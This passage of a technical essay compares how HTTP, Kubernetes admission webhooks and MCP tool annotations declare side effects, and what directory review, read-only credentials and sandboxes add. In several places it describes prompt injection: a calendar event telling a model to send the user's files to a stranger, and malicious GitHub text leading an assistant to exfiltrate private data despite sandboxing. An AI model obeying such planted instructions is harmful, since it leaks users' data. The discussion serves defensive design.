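The IETF published its answer in 2017 as RFC 8058. The sender adds another header declaring that the address accepts one-click requests. When the user presses "unsubscribe", the mail program sends a POST to that address with a short fixed message, and the sender removes the user without asking anything further. A scanner that only fetches the address with GET does not unsubscribe anybody. RFC 8058 also forbids mail programs from sending the POST without the user's consent, because automatic POST requests would unsubscribe people who had not asked to be removed.

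## The view that a declaration is a condition for proceeding: Kubernetes admission webhooks

Google's accelerator acted on a declaration that many developers had made without thinking. Kubernetes is stricter about dry runs. Its API server rejects the whole request unless every matching webhook's configuration declares that the call will have no side effects.

### The path of a write request

Kubernetes represents everything it manages as objects. A Deployment object, for example, records which program to run and how many copies of it. Clients change objects by sending POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE requests to the API server. According to Kubernetes' *API Overview*, the server keeps its state in a database called etcd.

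Before storing a change, the API server calls the mutating webhooks whose rules match the request. Each one can reject the request or return a patch, for example one that sets the number of copies to three. The server then checks that the resulting object is valid and calls the matching validating webhooks, which can reject the object but not alter it. If no webhook rejects it, the server stores the object.

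The server calls every webhook with POST, so the HTTP method doesn't distinguish a webhook that only checks a number from one that also writes to an outside database. The reply contains a yes or no, and perhaps a patch and some warnings, but no record of what else the webhook did.

Side effects at this stage cause problems even without dry runs, because a webhook's approval doesn't guarantee that the server will store the object. A later webhook may alter or reject it, another write may conflict with it, or the server may lose power. Kubernetes therefore requires any webhook with side effects to have a way to reconcile them, such as a separate program that periodically checks the outside records against the cluster and corrects them. For example, if a webhook adds a workload to an inventory and the request then fails, this program has to remove the entry.

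The server may also call a mutating webhook again during the same request if other components have changed the object since the first call. Mutating webhooks must therefore be idempotent, and the documentation recommends using a validating webhook for anything with side effects.

### Why a dry run needs the declaration

Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018) proposed dry runs, which show users whether a request would succeed and what it would produce. A client adds `dryRun=All` to a request, and the server processes the request normally but does not save the result. The response should be as close as possible to the real one. For instance, a dry run that tries to create an object whose name is already in use returns the usual error. The server leaves a few values empty, including the object's unique identifier, because a real request would generate a different one.

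A dry run is useful only if it changes nothing. The proposal's example of a side effect is the built-in quota check, which adjusts the remaining quota based on the values in a request. If it did this during dry runs, a user who tested a ten-processor workload five times could use up a quota of fifty processors without starting anything. Reconciliation would eventually correct the remaining quota, but another goal of the proposal was to keep reconciliation systems from being overwhelmed by requests that would never take effect.

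Kubernetes' developers could fix the quota check themselves because it is part of the API server. Other people write the webhooks, so the server can include `dryRun: true` in its request to a webhook but can't make the webhook's code act on it. The developers therefore added a field in which each webhook's configuration declares whether dry runs are harmless.

The proposal's first draft already included the plan to make webhooks declare support for dry runs and to reject dry runs involving webhooks that hadn't. According to Kubernetes' *Add admission api changes to dry run kep*, a later edit to the proposal, the first draft also stated that admission controllers (the components that check requests at this stage, including webhooks) were not supposed to have side effects, but that some did anyway. The edit permitted side effects as long as something reconciled them, and kept the declaration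 for dry runs.

### Four values, later two

The `sideEffects` field originally had four possible values, which Kubernetes defines in its code documentation. The last column shows which of them v1, the current version of the configuration format, accepts.

| Value | What it declares | Result of a dry run | Accepted in v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `None` | Calling the webhook has no side effects | The server calls the webhook | Yes |
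| `NoneOnDryRun` | A call may have side effects, but the webhook suppresses them in a dry run | The server calls the webhook | Yes |
| `Some` | A call may have side effects | The server refuses the request | No |
| `Unknown` | Nothing is known about side effects | The server refuses the request | No |

In the older v1beta1 format, all four values were valid and the field was optional. If an author left it out, the server filled in `Unknown`. Under this pessimistic default, the server refused the dry run and gave the user no way to override the refusal.

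The original 2018 proposal had a simpler yes-or-no field called `dryRunnable`. Kubernetes' own conventions advised against such fields because many later need more options, but the proposal justified this one as temporary. Version 1 of the format would default to "yes", and version 2 would drop the field and treat every webhook as supporting dry runs.

The developers ended up with the larger set of options that the conventions had predicted, but v1 is stricter than v1beta1. According to Kubernetes' *Deprecated API Migration Guide*, v1 removes the field's default, requires a value and permits only `None` and `NoneOnDryRun`. Kubernetes has offered v1 since release 1.16 and stopped serving v1beta1 in release 1.22. Configurations stored earlier remain accessible, however, and *validating webhook.rs*, a Rust version of the Kubernetes definitions, notes that webhooks created through v1beta1 may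 still have `Some` or `Unknown`.

### A dry-run deletion with two webhooks

Suppose a cluster runs a Deployment called `billing`, and two validating webhooks match requests to delete Deployments. The first, `hours.example.com`, rejects deletions outside working hours and declares `None`. The second, `inventory.example.com`, removes deleted workloads from an inventory on another company's server. Its configuration dates from v1beta1 and nobody filled in the field, so the value is `Unknown`. An administrator wants to preview the deletion:

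`kubectl delete deployment billing --dry-run=server`

The server answers with HTTP status 400 and this error:

`Error from server (BadRequest): admission webhook "inventory.example.com" does not support dry run`

The server never calls the inventory webhook, so the inventory doesn't change. The server has only read the field, though the error's wording suggests that it has learned something about the webhook itself. Kubernetes' *package errors* (2025) documents the function that creates this error, and its only input is the webhook's name.

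Setting the webhook's failure policy to `Ignore` should not prevent the refusal, because that policy applies only when a call fails, and here the server makes no call. With this setting, a request can therefore proceed when the webhook is offline but be refused when the webhook's declaration is missing.

Now the administrator changes `Unknown` to `None` without changing the webhook's code. The same command succeeds. The server sends both webhooks a request marked `dryRun: true`, but the inventory webhook's code doesn't check for that mark, so it removes `billing` from the inventory. The Deployment is still running, and the administrator sees only that the preview worked. The inventory stays wrong until a reconciliation program corrects it, if there is one.

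The API server can't detect this because it has no access to the webhook's code or to the traffic between the webhook and the inventory. A proper fix requires the author to make the webhook skip the removal when a request has `dryRun: true`, and then declare `NoneOnDryRun`.

### Real refusals

Elastic Cloud on Kubernetes (ECK) runs the Elasticsearch search engine on a cluster. In *ECK 1.4.1 dry run is not working*, a thread on Elastic's support forum, a user reported that the API server was rejecting dry runs with the error above. All nine of ECK's webhooks still had the value `Unknown` after an upgrade.

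According to the reply, Elastic offered two ways to install ECK. One was a Helm chart, a package whose contents can vary with the cluster, and it set the field correctly if the cluster supported it. The other was a fixed file that omitted the field because Elastic still supported some versions of Kubernetes that did not recognise it. People who used that file had to set the field themselves. The field was therefore missing for compatibility reasons, and its absence gave no information about what the webhooks did.

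It also meant that the person who filled in the declaration might not be the person who wrote the code. An administrator who follows the forum's advice relies on Elastic's word that the webhooks are harmless. That is probably safe with Elastic, but the API server treats the administrator's edit the same way as a declaration from the webhook's developers.

One missing declaration can also block unrelated software, because a dry run fails if any matching webhook doesn't declare an acceptable value. In *Juju 2.8 creates admission webhook without dry run support*, Koski reported that a webhook created by Juju, Canonical's tool for deploying applications, kept part of the networking software Istio from finishing its setup. Istio checked the cluster's existing infrastructure as it started, and Koski thought the problem would disappear if Juju's webhook supported dry runs. A 2020 bug report to Red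 Hat said that an Amazon identity webhook made a dry run for a minimal "hello" program fail in a test build of Red Hat's OpenShift platform. The same dry run had worked in the previous version.

### Kopf's optimistic default

Kopf is a framework for writing Kubernetes extensions in Python. A developer writes a function that checks or alters an object, and Kopf turns it into a webhook. If the developer enables automatic management, Kopf also writes the webhook's configuration. Kopf's *Admission control* describes a `side_effects` option. The default, false, means that the function has no side effects. If the developer sets it to true, the function may have side effects in normal operation but must have none in a dry run.

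Neither setting leads to a refused dry run. If a developer has never heard of the option, the framework declares no side effects for them, whereas leaving the value out under v1beta1 would have produced `Unknown`. The v1 requirement to supply a value doesn't prevent this, because the API server receives a value and can't detect that a framework chose it.

Kopf's default is probably right most of the time. Most webhooks have no outside effects, and the sample functions in Kopf's guide only check or adjust numbers. Refusing dry runs for all of them would inconvenience many users to catch a few careless authors. But Kopf could have required an explicit choice, as it does when a developer defines admission functions without configuring a server to receive the requests. In that case, the program stops at startup with an explanation.

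Copying a sample configuration can also lead to a false declaration. The first sample in the Kubernetes webhook guide includes `sideEffects: None`, and a developer who adapts it for a webhook that writes to an inventory must notice and change that line.

### What a successful dry run leaves out

Even if every declaration is true, a dry run covers only the request's passage through the API server. Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*, a guide to previewing changes in software that runs services on Kubernetes, lists the steps as admission, setting default values, and validation. Much of what Kubernetes does happens after an object has been stored or deleted, so a dry run does not cover it.

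Most of this later work is done by controllers, which are programs that watch the stored objects and act to make the cluster match them. When somebody creates a Deployment, controllers create the objects that represent its running copies, and other components start the programs. A dry run doesn't store the new Deployment, so the controllers have nothing to react to. The dry run can therefore accept a request for 500 copies as valid even if the cluster has room for only 20.

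Deleting an object can have even larger effects that a dry run neither triggers nor lists. The garbage collector removes objects whose owner no longer exists, so deleting a Deployment normally also removes its running copies. A finalizer is a marker that keeps an object from disappearing until a controller has finished cleaning up, which may include deleting a disk or load balancer at a cloud provider. If the controller is broken, the object can remain half-deleted indefinitely.

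An agent that previews every write would therefore learn about permission problems, invalid objects and webhook rejections, but the preview shows only the API server's response, not everything the request would affect. For example, the agent would not learn that deleting one namespace (a named group of objects) would remove a customer's database along with everything else in the group.

### Policies that need no declaration

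Kubernetes offers another way to check requests that avoids the problem of false declarations. An administrator can write a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, a rule in the Common Expression Language (CEL), which the API server evaluates itself. The rule `object.spec.replicas <= 5`, for example, rejects any Deployment with more than five copies. A CEL expression computes a value from its input, and the server uses that value to decide whether to admit the request. The expression cannot write a file, open a network connection or change an object in the cluster.

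Such a policy has no `sideEffects` field because its author has no side effects to declare. It is safe in a dry run because of the language it is written in and the server that evaluates it. A careless or dishonest author can still write a bad rule, such as one that blocks every deployment, but can't write one that deletes an inventory entry.

The restriction also limits what a policy can check. A CEL rule can require that a program come from a particular registry by looking at its name, but it can't contact a signing service to check the program's signature, as a webhook can. Administrators can replace many simple checking webhooks with policies, but they still need webhooks, and declarations about them, for checks that depend on outside systems.

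### What the condition rewards

The best argument for making a declaration a condition for proceeding is that omitting it then has consequences. In a blog post, Kubernetes (2019) told webhook authors that the server would process dry runs only if all admission controllers explicitly announced that they had no side effects in that mode. An author who did nothing would soon hear from users, because the error message names the webhook. Koski's report about Juju, for example, received high priority, and Canonical released a fix. MCP's specification also sets worst-case defaults for unlabelled tools, but each host decides how to act on them, so an author who omits the labels may never hear a complaint.

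Refusing a dry run also damages nothing, because the user has asked only for a preview and can wait for somebody to repair the configuration. Refusing real changes for lack of a declaration would be much more disruptive, and Kubernetes doesn't do it. A webhook marked `Some` or `Unknown` still receives ordinary requests and can cause side effects when it handles them.

However, webhook authors are under pressure to declare an acceptable value, whether or not it is true. An author whose users complain can make the error disappear either by spending a day finding every outside write in the code and making each one respect `dryRun: true`, or by typing `None` in a few seconds. The ECK, Juju and OpenShift reports don't show anybody knowingly declaring a false `None`, but such a declaration would rarely be reported, because the person who runs the preview sees it succeed.

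The move to v1 increased this pressure. An author who hasn't examined the code can no longer declare `Unknown`, and one whose webhook can't suppress its side effects can no longer declare `Some`. They have to examine or change the code, give up the webhook, or make a claim without good grounds. Some will examine or change the code, which is presumably what Kubernetes' developers wanted. But administrators can no longer see which webhooks nobody has examined, as they could under v1beta1, because a guess now looks the same as a careful answer.

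An administrator who doubts a declaration can test the webhook. Kopf's guide shows how to save a sample request marked `dryRun: true` and send it to a webhook from the command line. Doing this in an isolated test cluster while recording the webhook's outgoing connections would expose the inventory webhook. The test would miss a side effect that occurs only for a kind of object not in the sample request.

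## The view that a declaration is a hint worth what its source is worth: MCP tool annotations

An MCP host may connect to servers run by people its user has never heard of. HTTP makes a site's owner responsible for a false declaration, and Kubernetes refuses a dry run if a declaration is missing. MCP does neither. A server can leave its tools without annotations, and a host must treat any annotations as untrusted unless it trusts the server.

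### Why the HTTP method doesn't help

Remote MCP servers receive tool calls over HTTP, but the calls don't use HTTP's methods to separate reading from writing. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the client to send every message as a POST to a single address. Its example of a weather lookup includes these lines:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: get_weather
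```

MCP's HTTP transport accepts tool calls only as POST requests, so a call that deleted a customer database would look the same as a weather lookup except for the tool's name. A proxy that allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, like the one OpenAI offers for Codex, would block both. Developers can't use the new QUERY method for harmless lookups, because the transport doesn't accept it. Some MCP servers run on the user's machine and exchange messages with the host without HTTP, so their calls have no method.

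The `Mcp-Name` header, which became mandatory in July 2026, lets a proxy identify the tool a request calls without reading the body. The server must reject the request if the header and the body name different tools, so an agent can't get a deletion past the proxy by putting `get_weather` in the header. But the server's author chose the name, and no header describes the tool's effect. To allow only read-only tools, a proxy would have to get the server's tool list and look up the hints there.

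### The four hints and their defaults

Each hint is an optional true-or-false field in the tool's definition. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for C# developers, explains what each value means and what a client should assume if the field is missing.

| Hint | Meaning of `true` | Meaning of `false` | If missing, assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool only reads | The tool can change its environment | `false` |
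| `destructiveHint` | The tool can make destructive changes | The tool only adds things | `true` |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | A repeat has a further effect | `false` |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool can deal with an unpredictable set of outside parties, as a web search does | The tool works in a closed, well-defined domain | `true` |

Suppose a server that the host trusts offers this tool:

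```json
{
  "name": "add_note",
  "description": "Adds a note to a customer's record",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "customer": { "type": "string" },
      "text": { "type": "string" }
    }
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": false
  }
}
```

The host can conclude that the tool writes something but doesn't delete or overwrite anything, so the host doesn't need to warn about deletion. Since `idempotentHint` is missing, the host should assume a second call would add a second note, and shouldn't automatically retry after a timeout. Since `openWorldHint` is missing too, it should assume the tool may deal with outside parties and may return text written by a stranger.

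If a tool declared only `readOnlyHint: true` and the host filled in each missing field with its default, the tool would be marked both read-only and destructive, and the host might warn about a deletion that can't happen. The reference page describes `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` as "most relevant when the tool modifies its environment", so the host can ignore both for a read-only tool. It still needs `openWorldHint`, because a tool that changes nothing can return a web page containing an attacker's instructions.

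### What use is a flag that nobody can trust?

MCP added the hints in its revision of 26 March 2025. According to MCP Blog (2026), an unofficial site, Basil Hosmer of Anthropic wrote the change. The official Model Context Protocol blog quotes part of the discussion. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered how a client "makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the display title, and especially those that describe what a tool does.

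As a compromise, the specification calls every annotation a hint and lets each client decide how much to trust it based on what the client knows about the server. Some of the project's developer documentation is closer to Hosmer's position. Model Context Protocol's *Variable ToolAnnotationsSchema*, a reference page for TypeScript developers, says clients should "never make tool use decisions" based on annotations from untrusted servers. Read strictly, that would stop a host from acting even on an untrusted server's warning that a tool deletes files.

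A year later, *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) gave a longer answer to Spahr-Summers's question. A host can use the hints to decide when to ask for confirmation, and it can also feed them into a policy engine, which is software that applies rules such as "no destructive tools without approval". The hints needn't be perfectly reliable if the engine also checks other evidence. For example, it could hold back a tool that is annotated as read-only but named `delete_file`.

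The Model Context Protocol post also says that hints don't help a model resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. A calendar server may label all its tools correctly and still return an event whose description contains instructions to send the user's files to a stranger. At most, a label lets the host tighten its approvals once the model has read such content. The post recommends network controls or sandboxing to guarantee that a tool can't send data out.

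### "Hint or contract?"

The post also proposes five questions for anyone who wants to add an annotation:

- What would a client do differently because of it?
- Is it useful without trust in the server?
- Could a private metadata field do the job?
- Does it help a client reason about tools in combination?
- Is it a hint or a contract?

Jonathan Hefner, another maintainer, had raised the question about client behaviour when he reviewed an early draft of one proposal, because he couldn't see what a client would do with the new annotations. The private field, `_meta`, suits a company that runs both the host and the server. The company could define a label such as `com.example/costs-money` without asking anybody, though other companies' hosts would ignore it.

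The last question matters most for a safeguard. If a proposal is useful only when the annotation is true, the maintainers regard it as a request for a contract, which belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime. By "contract" they mean something that software enforces, whereas HTTP's contract only determines who is at fault.

`readOnlyHint` doesn't obviously pass this test. Its main use is to let a host skip the confirmation dialog, which the post says makes sense only if the host believes the hint. The best defence is that the maintainers don't require every label to be true. They say hints work best when they remain useful even if some servers get them wrong. If a host skips two hundred dialogs and one of those calls marks an invoice as seen, the user has probably still gained, though probably not if the call pays the invoice. So `readOnlyHint` works as a hint where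 an occasional unannounced write would do little harm, but it doesn't indicate how much harm a mistake would do.

### Warnings and assurances

Every hint has one value that calls for caution (a warning) and another that permits less caution (an assurance). A host that acts on a false warning asks its user an unnecessary question, while a host that acts on a false assurance may delete the user's files without asking. A host can therefore act on a warning from any server, but it needs a reason to trust the server before it acts on an assurance.

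The defaults make warnings less useful than this suggests. All four defaults are cautious, so a host that follows the specification already treats an unlabelled tool as destructive. If an unknown server adds `destructiveHint: true`, the host's behaviour doesn't change. Only an assurance could change it, and the host has no reason to trust one from that server. A host this strict therefore loses almost nothing by following Hosmer's rule. Warnings from unknown servers mainly help laxer hosts, such as one that runs unlabelled tools without asking.

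Suppose a server marks all thirty of its tools as destructive, including its search tool. A host that follows the labels will ask the user before every search. The operator gains little, since users will find the server tedious and a strict host would have asked just as often without labels.

But the extra prompts use up the user's attention. Somebody who has just approved 29 searches will probably approve the deletion that follows, even if it comes from a different server. A malicious operator could trigger the extra prompts on purpose. The host can limit the damage by treating a server that marks everything destructive as if it had marked nothing. It can also make its prompts more informative. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends showing users a tool's inputs before the call, and users are less likely to approve a deletion by reflex if the prompt names the folder to be deleted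 than if it only labels the call "destructive".

Accurate warnings are also poor evidence that a server's assurances are true. A dishonest operator could correctly label nine tools as destructive and falsely label a tenth as read-only. If the host trusted the server because those nine labels were accurate, it would run the tenth tool without asking the user.

### Servers run by the same organisation

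The simplest reason to trust a hint is that the same organisation runs the host and the server. The maintainers contrast a company's internal servers, which sit behind a login, with a random server from the internet. The company has no motive to deceive itself, and it can read its own server's code, test the hints and correct any that are wrong.

Judging a label by its source protects against lies but not mistakes, because the host will also accept a wrong label from a colleague. A company that skips confirmations for its internal tools should test their labels like any other code that can cause damage.

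Most users don't run their own servers. According to the maintainers, most clients treat installing a server as sufficient evidence of trust, although a user may have read only its name and a short description before installing it. An app directory could provide better evidence if somebody checked the labels before listing the server.

### What Anthropic's directory checks

Anthropic runs a directory of connectors, which are MCP servers that users can add to Claude. Its review criteria require every tool to have a title and the applicable hint, either `readOnlyHint: true` if the tool only reads data or `destructiveHint: true` if it modifies or deletes data. Claude uses these hints to set permissions. It can run read-only tools without asking the user to confirm each call, but it always asks before running destructive ones. According to Anthropic's help page *What is MCP?*, missing annotations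 are the most common problem and account for 30% of rejections.

Anthropic also rejects any tool that accepts both safe and unsafe HTTP methods, even if the description explains which operations are safe. A general tool called `api_request` could fetch an invoice in one call and delete it in the next. No single label would fit both calls, so a cautious client would have to prompt the user before every call. If the developer splits the tool into one that reads and one that deletes, each can have an accurate label. Anthropic is in effect using HTTP's distinction between safe and unsafe methods to make MCP's hints more informative.

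The checks on whether labels are true are weaker. By default, Anthropic scans a new server automatically for policy compliance and lists it as a "Community" connector. It may then select especially useful connectors for "Verified" review, in which people run a functional test of each tool. But Claude runs a connector's tools the same way whether the connector is Community or Verified. If the automatic scan misses a tool that writes data but is labelled read-only, that tool can run without a prompt, just as a tested one can.

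### What OpenAI's directory checks

OpenAI's directory lists plugins for ChatGPT and Codex, and a plugin can include an MCP server. The submission form requires explicit values for three hints: `readOnlyHint`, `openWorldHint` and `destructiveHint`. In *MCP submission blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complained that the form required them even though the server already supplied them. Another thread, *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, cites OpenAI documentation that lists `idempotentHint` as optional.

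The developer must also justify each value in writing. According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, the justification can't override the hint. If the server declares `readOnlyHint: false`, writing that the tool is "functionally read-only" doesn't help. The developer has to change the hint on the server and have OpenAI scan it again.

OpenAI does more than check that the fields are present. The developer in the rejection thread quoted a notice saying that one or more annotations did not appear to match the tool's behaviour. In *Upload and submit your plugin*, OpenAI asks for a test account, a video, five cases in which the plugin should work and three in which it shouldn't act. A reviewer with these materials could notice that a supposedly read-only tool had changed a record in the test account, but would be less likely to notice a write to another system, because the tool's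 response needn't mention it.

After publication, OpenAI scans the server daily and compares its tool definitions with the approved ones. If a definition changes, the old one stays in use until the new one passes automated checks. However, OpenAI keeps only the definition, not the server's code, and changes to the code take effect before a scan can find them. If a developer changes what a tool does but not its definition, the daily comparison will find no difference.

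A published label can be wrong for a time even when the developer updates it honestly. If a read-only tool starts writing and its label changes on the same day, ChatGPT immediately starts calling the new code, but the published definition still marks the tool as read-only until the new definition passes the checks. OpenAI asks developers to keep their servers compatible with the published definition in the meantime. For a change like this, it is safer to put the new behaviour in a separate tool, which users can't reach until it has passed the checks.

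Directory review therefore makes a hint more trustworthy, but not reliable. It catches missing labels and probably many that are wrong through carelessness. OpenAI also requires publishers to verify their identity, so an operator who lies risks its reputation and its listing. This restores some of the responsibility that HTTP assigns to site owners, and OpenAI, unlike the IETF, can remove an offender from its directory.

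### One label, several meanings

Even a carefully checked label may mislead a host, because the directories define the hints slightly differently from the protocol. An email tool adds a message to an inbox and deletes nothing, so it seems to be non-destructive under MCP's definition. OpenAI counts any irreversible outcome as destructive, including a message that can't be unsent. Anthropic applies the label to tools that "modify or delete data", which could include a tool that only adds a line to a document. A developer who wants one server to satisfy all three definitions will probably choose the most cautious value, and users of other hosts will then see more warnings than they would under MCP's definition.

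OpenAI's definition of read-only is stricter than HTTP's definition of safe. A GET request is still safe if the server logs it, but under OpenAI's definition, a tool that writes logs is not read-only. Taken literally, this would disqualify almost any search tool whose operator keeps ordinary server logs. I doubt many developers read it that way.

The difference over `openWorldHint` could do more harm. OpenAI tells developers to set it to `false` if a tool works only within a private account, even when another company hosts the account. A tool that searches the user's mailbox seems to qualify. But anyone can send an email to that mailbox, and the protocol's maintainers use the hint partly to decide whether a tool's output needs scrutiny. A host that relaxed its checks for tools marked `openWorldHint: false` would give less scrutiny to text written by strangers.

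### Proposals for more hints

By April 2026, the Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* counted six proposals to change the annotations, one more than the maintainers had counted in March. The charter created an Interest Group to consider them together. Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI lead the group, and its other members include people from Microsoft and Cloudflare. It can only recommend changes. Its initial agenda listed four draft proposals, which cover checks before a tool runs, labels for trust and sensitivity, a broader set of tool annotations, and model preferences for tools.

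The group is also considering whether to let annotations change between calls. This could solve the catch-all tool problem, because a server could declare one call to `api_request` read-only and the next one destructive. Another possibility is to annotate responses as well as tools, so a server could mark a particular search result as private.

Both changes would make declarations more precise, but the server would still write them, so a host would have no more reason to trust a server it doesn't know. Annotations that change between calls would also be harder for a directory to review than fixed ones, because a reviewer can't examine every label the server might produce after publication.

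### Lost responses and the July 2026 revision

The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* for the 28 July 2026 revision has no entry for the four hints, but one change to the transport makes `idempotentHint` more important.

A server can answer a tool call with a stream of progress reports followed by the result. In earlier revisions, a client that lost its connection could resume the stream from the last message it had received. The new revision removes this feature. If the stream breaks, the response is lost, and the client "MUST re-issue" the call "as a new request with a new request ID".

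The Model Context Protocol specification has an example of a shopping server with a tool called `add_item`. Suppose an agent calls it to put a kettle in the basket. The server adds the kettle, but the user's Wi-Fi drops before the result arrives. The server must treat the broken stream as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as it can, but stopping doesn't remove the kettle it has already added. The client then sends the call again with a new request ID, so the server can't use the ID to recognise the repeat, and the basket may end up with two kettles. If the tool had placed the order instead, the user might have paid twice.

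The more sensible reading of the rule is that a client that still wants the result of a lost call has to send a new request, because it can no longer resume the old one. A literal reading, in which clients must repeat every lost call whatever the tool does, would conflict with HTTP's advice not to resend a POST automatically unless the client has some way to know that a repeat is harmless. The host therefore has to decide whether to repeat the call without asking the user. A trusted `idempotentHint: true` meets HTTP's condition for doing so. If the hint is missing, the host should assume that a repeat would have a further effect, and check what happened or ask the user first.

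Yet neither directory appears to require `idempotentHint`. OpenAI's form requires the other three hints, and Anthropic's criteria mention only `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint`. OpenAI's developer guidelines, *Plugins*, say that tools should be safe to retry where possible or should explicitly indicate when a retry may repeat their effects. A developer can follow that advice by putting a warning in the tool's prose description and leaving `idempotentHint` blank. The warning may then reach the model, but the software that resends lost requests has only the hint's default value.

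## The view that declarations are no security boundary, and the controls offered instead

A security boundary is a control that holds even if the software behind it is faulty or hostile. MCP's maintainers don't claim that their hints provide one. On the project's blog, they tell client developers to keep their "actual safety guarantees in deterministic controls".

The argument for ignoring the hints is that the server's operator writes them, while a safeguard is supposed to constrain the server. A dishonest operator can write a false hint as easily as a true one, so hints are most reliable on the servers that need the least monitoring.

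Honest developers can also get labels wrong without noticing. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that MCP has no built-in way to check a tool's description against its code. The same is true of the hints. Unlike a mistyped variable name, which usually causes an error message, a wrong `readOnlyHint` leaves the tool running normally.

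Checking a label covers only the code running at the time. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists 38 threats to MCP systems, including changes in behaviour after an audit. According to the paper, MCP doesn't require cryptographic proof of a server's identity or of the integrity of its content, so trust rests on a URL or a local path. The operator of a remote server can replace all the code behind that URL between two calls.

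### A report that deletes

Suppose a shop's MCP server has a tool called `monthly_sales`, labelled `readOnlyHint: true`. It connects to the shop's order database, which a cloud provider hosts, and returns last month's total. After writing the label, the developer added a command that deletes orders more than two years old to make reports faster, but nobody changed the label. Now an agent calls the tool to answer a question about June.

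If the annotation is the only control and the host trusts the server, the host skips the confirmation dialog and forwards the call. The tool deletes the old orders and returns the correct total for June, so the result shows neither the agent nor the user any sign of a problem. The shop may not discover the deletion until its accountant asks for an order from three years ago.

If the shop instead gives the server a read-only database account, the database refuses the deletion. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the error also aborts the transaction (a group of commands that succeed or fail together), so if the deletion and the report share a transaction, the report fails too. The failure is inconvenient, but it helps the shop find the incorrect label. The danger is that somebody will fix the report by restoring write access, just as a Kubernetes administrator can make an error disappear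 by typing `None`.

Now suppose the shop keeps the original database account but runs the server in a sandbox on an employee's laptop. The server can't open the employee's other files, and a network rule blocks every address except the database's. The tool needs that address to read the orders, and it sends the deletion over the same connection. The sandbox works as configured, but the orders are still deleted because they are stored in the database, not on the laptop it protects.

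### What read-only credentials and sandboxes miss

The database itself enforces a read-only session by refusing certain commands, whoever sends them. PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* lists what a read-only transaction forbids, including inserting, updating or deleting rows in ordinary tables, emptying a table, and changing permissions. Read-only mode still allows changes to temporary tables and, according to the same page, "does not prevent all writes to disk".

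More seriously, a program can override a session's read-only default for an individual transaction. The setting protects against accidents, but it doesn't constrain a server that controls its own session. An account without write permission is stronger, because the server can't grant itself more rights. But a restricted account may still be able to delete rows by calling a function that runs with its owner's permissions. Combining the restricted account with read-only transactions closes some of these gaps.

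Neither control affects anything outside the database or stops a tool from disclosing what it reads. If `monthly_sales` also emailed the report to a supplier, the email would still go out.

A sandbox or network rule covers more kinds of effect, because the operating system or a proxy applies it to everything the program tries to do. Its weakness is the connections it has to leave open. Shen and colleagues describe an incident in which malicious text in public GitHub repositories led an assistant to take data from private ones. They write that the attack bypassed sandbox isolation because the agent had the necessary access and carried out the steps itself.

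Users also can't sandbox a remote MCP server, because it runs on somebody else's machine. They can sandbox the host, limit the data it sends and restrict any credential they give the server. A network rule can block the host from connecting to the server, but if the rule allows the connection, it doesn't limit what the server does with a request.

### GitHub's read-only mode

A server can also leave out tools that can write data. GitHub's MCP server, which gives agents access to code repositories, does this when an operator starts it with the `--read-only` option. According to GitHub (2026), this option takes priority over other settings, so the server omits a write tool even if the operator requests it by name. About 17% of users have enabled the mode, according to Model Context Protocol.

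In Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026), a developer called `create_repository`, a tool missing in read-only mode, and the server returned the error "unknown tool". Leaving the tool out is a stronger control than instructing the model not to write, because the call fails even if the model ignores the instruction.

The developer then read the source code and found that the server decides which tools to remove by checking each tool's own `ReadOnlyHint`. The mode therefore enforces the declarations but also depends on their being correct. If a GitHub programmer labelled a write tool as read-only by mistake, the server would still offer it. The risk is smaller than with an unknown server, because GitHub wrote both the tools and the labels and publishes the code.

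The filter can also fail. GitHub's server once ignored the read-only option when it ran over HTTP. In *feat(http): enforce static CLI flags as upper bound for per-request filtering*, the contributor SamMorrowDrums proposed a fix that makes the startup settings an upper limit, so later requests can remove available tools but not add them. *Read-Only Mode Fix* (2026), a developer's note about the database company Neon's MCP server, describes a similar fault. The code always set the read-only flag to false, so users with read-only tokens could still reach tools such as `delete_branch`.

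Classmethod's developer recommends combining read-only mode with a restricted access token. GitHub's main service can then refuse a write that gets past the MCP server's filter. But GitHub lists the same permission, `repo`, for the tool that reads details of automated workflows and the tool that starts them. A token with that permission allows both operations, so an operator who wants to allow only reading needs one of GitHub's fine-grained tokens.

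Read-only mode doesn't filter hostile instructions out of the text an agent reads. GitHub has a separate "lockdown" mode that withholds issues and comments on public repositories when they were written by people without permission to change the code. An operator can combine it with read-only mode to also limit what the agent writes.

### Labels written by the operator

For an operator who doesn't trust the server's labels, the simplest alternative is a list of permitted tools. GitHub (2025) shows a configuration that names only `get_file_contents` and `issue_read`. Any tool the developer adds later stays unavailable until the operator adds it to the list. GitHub's server also won't start if the list contains a name it doesn't recognise.

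The list gives the decision to somebody with a reason to be careful. But that person may have no better information than before, since the tool's name and description also come from the server's developer. The shop's administrator would probably have allowed `monthly_sales`. The list also identifies tools by name, so a tool stays on it when the code behind the name changes.

GitHub's own server can apply the list because the operator trusts GitHub. With an unknown server, the host or a proxy under the operator's control has to block tools that aren't on the list. GitHub also lets operators rewrite tool descriptions, which may change when the model chooses a tool but not what the tool does.

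### Pinning what somebody approved

Pinning means storing an approved version of something and refusing, or reviewing again, any version that differs. A host can pin a tool's definition by saving a hash, a short value computed from the text, and comparing it with a new hash each time the host connects. If the developer changes the description or a hint, the hash changes too.

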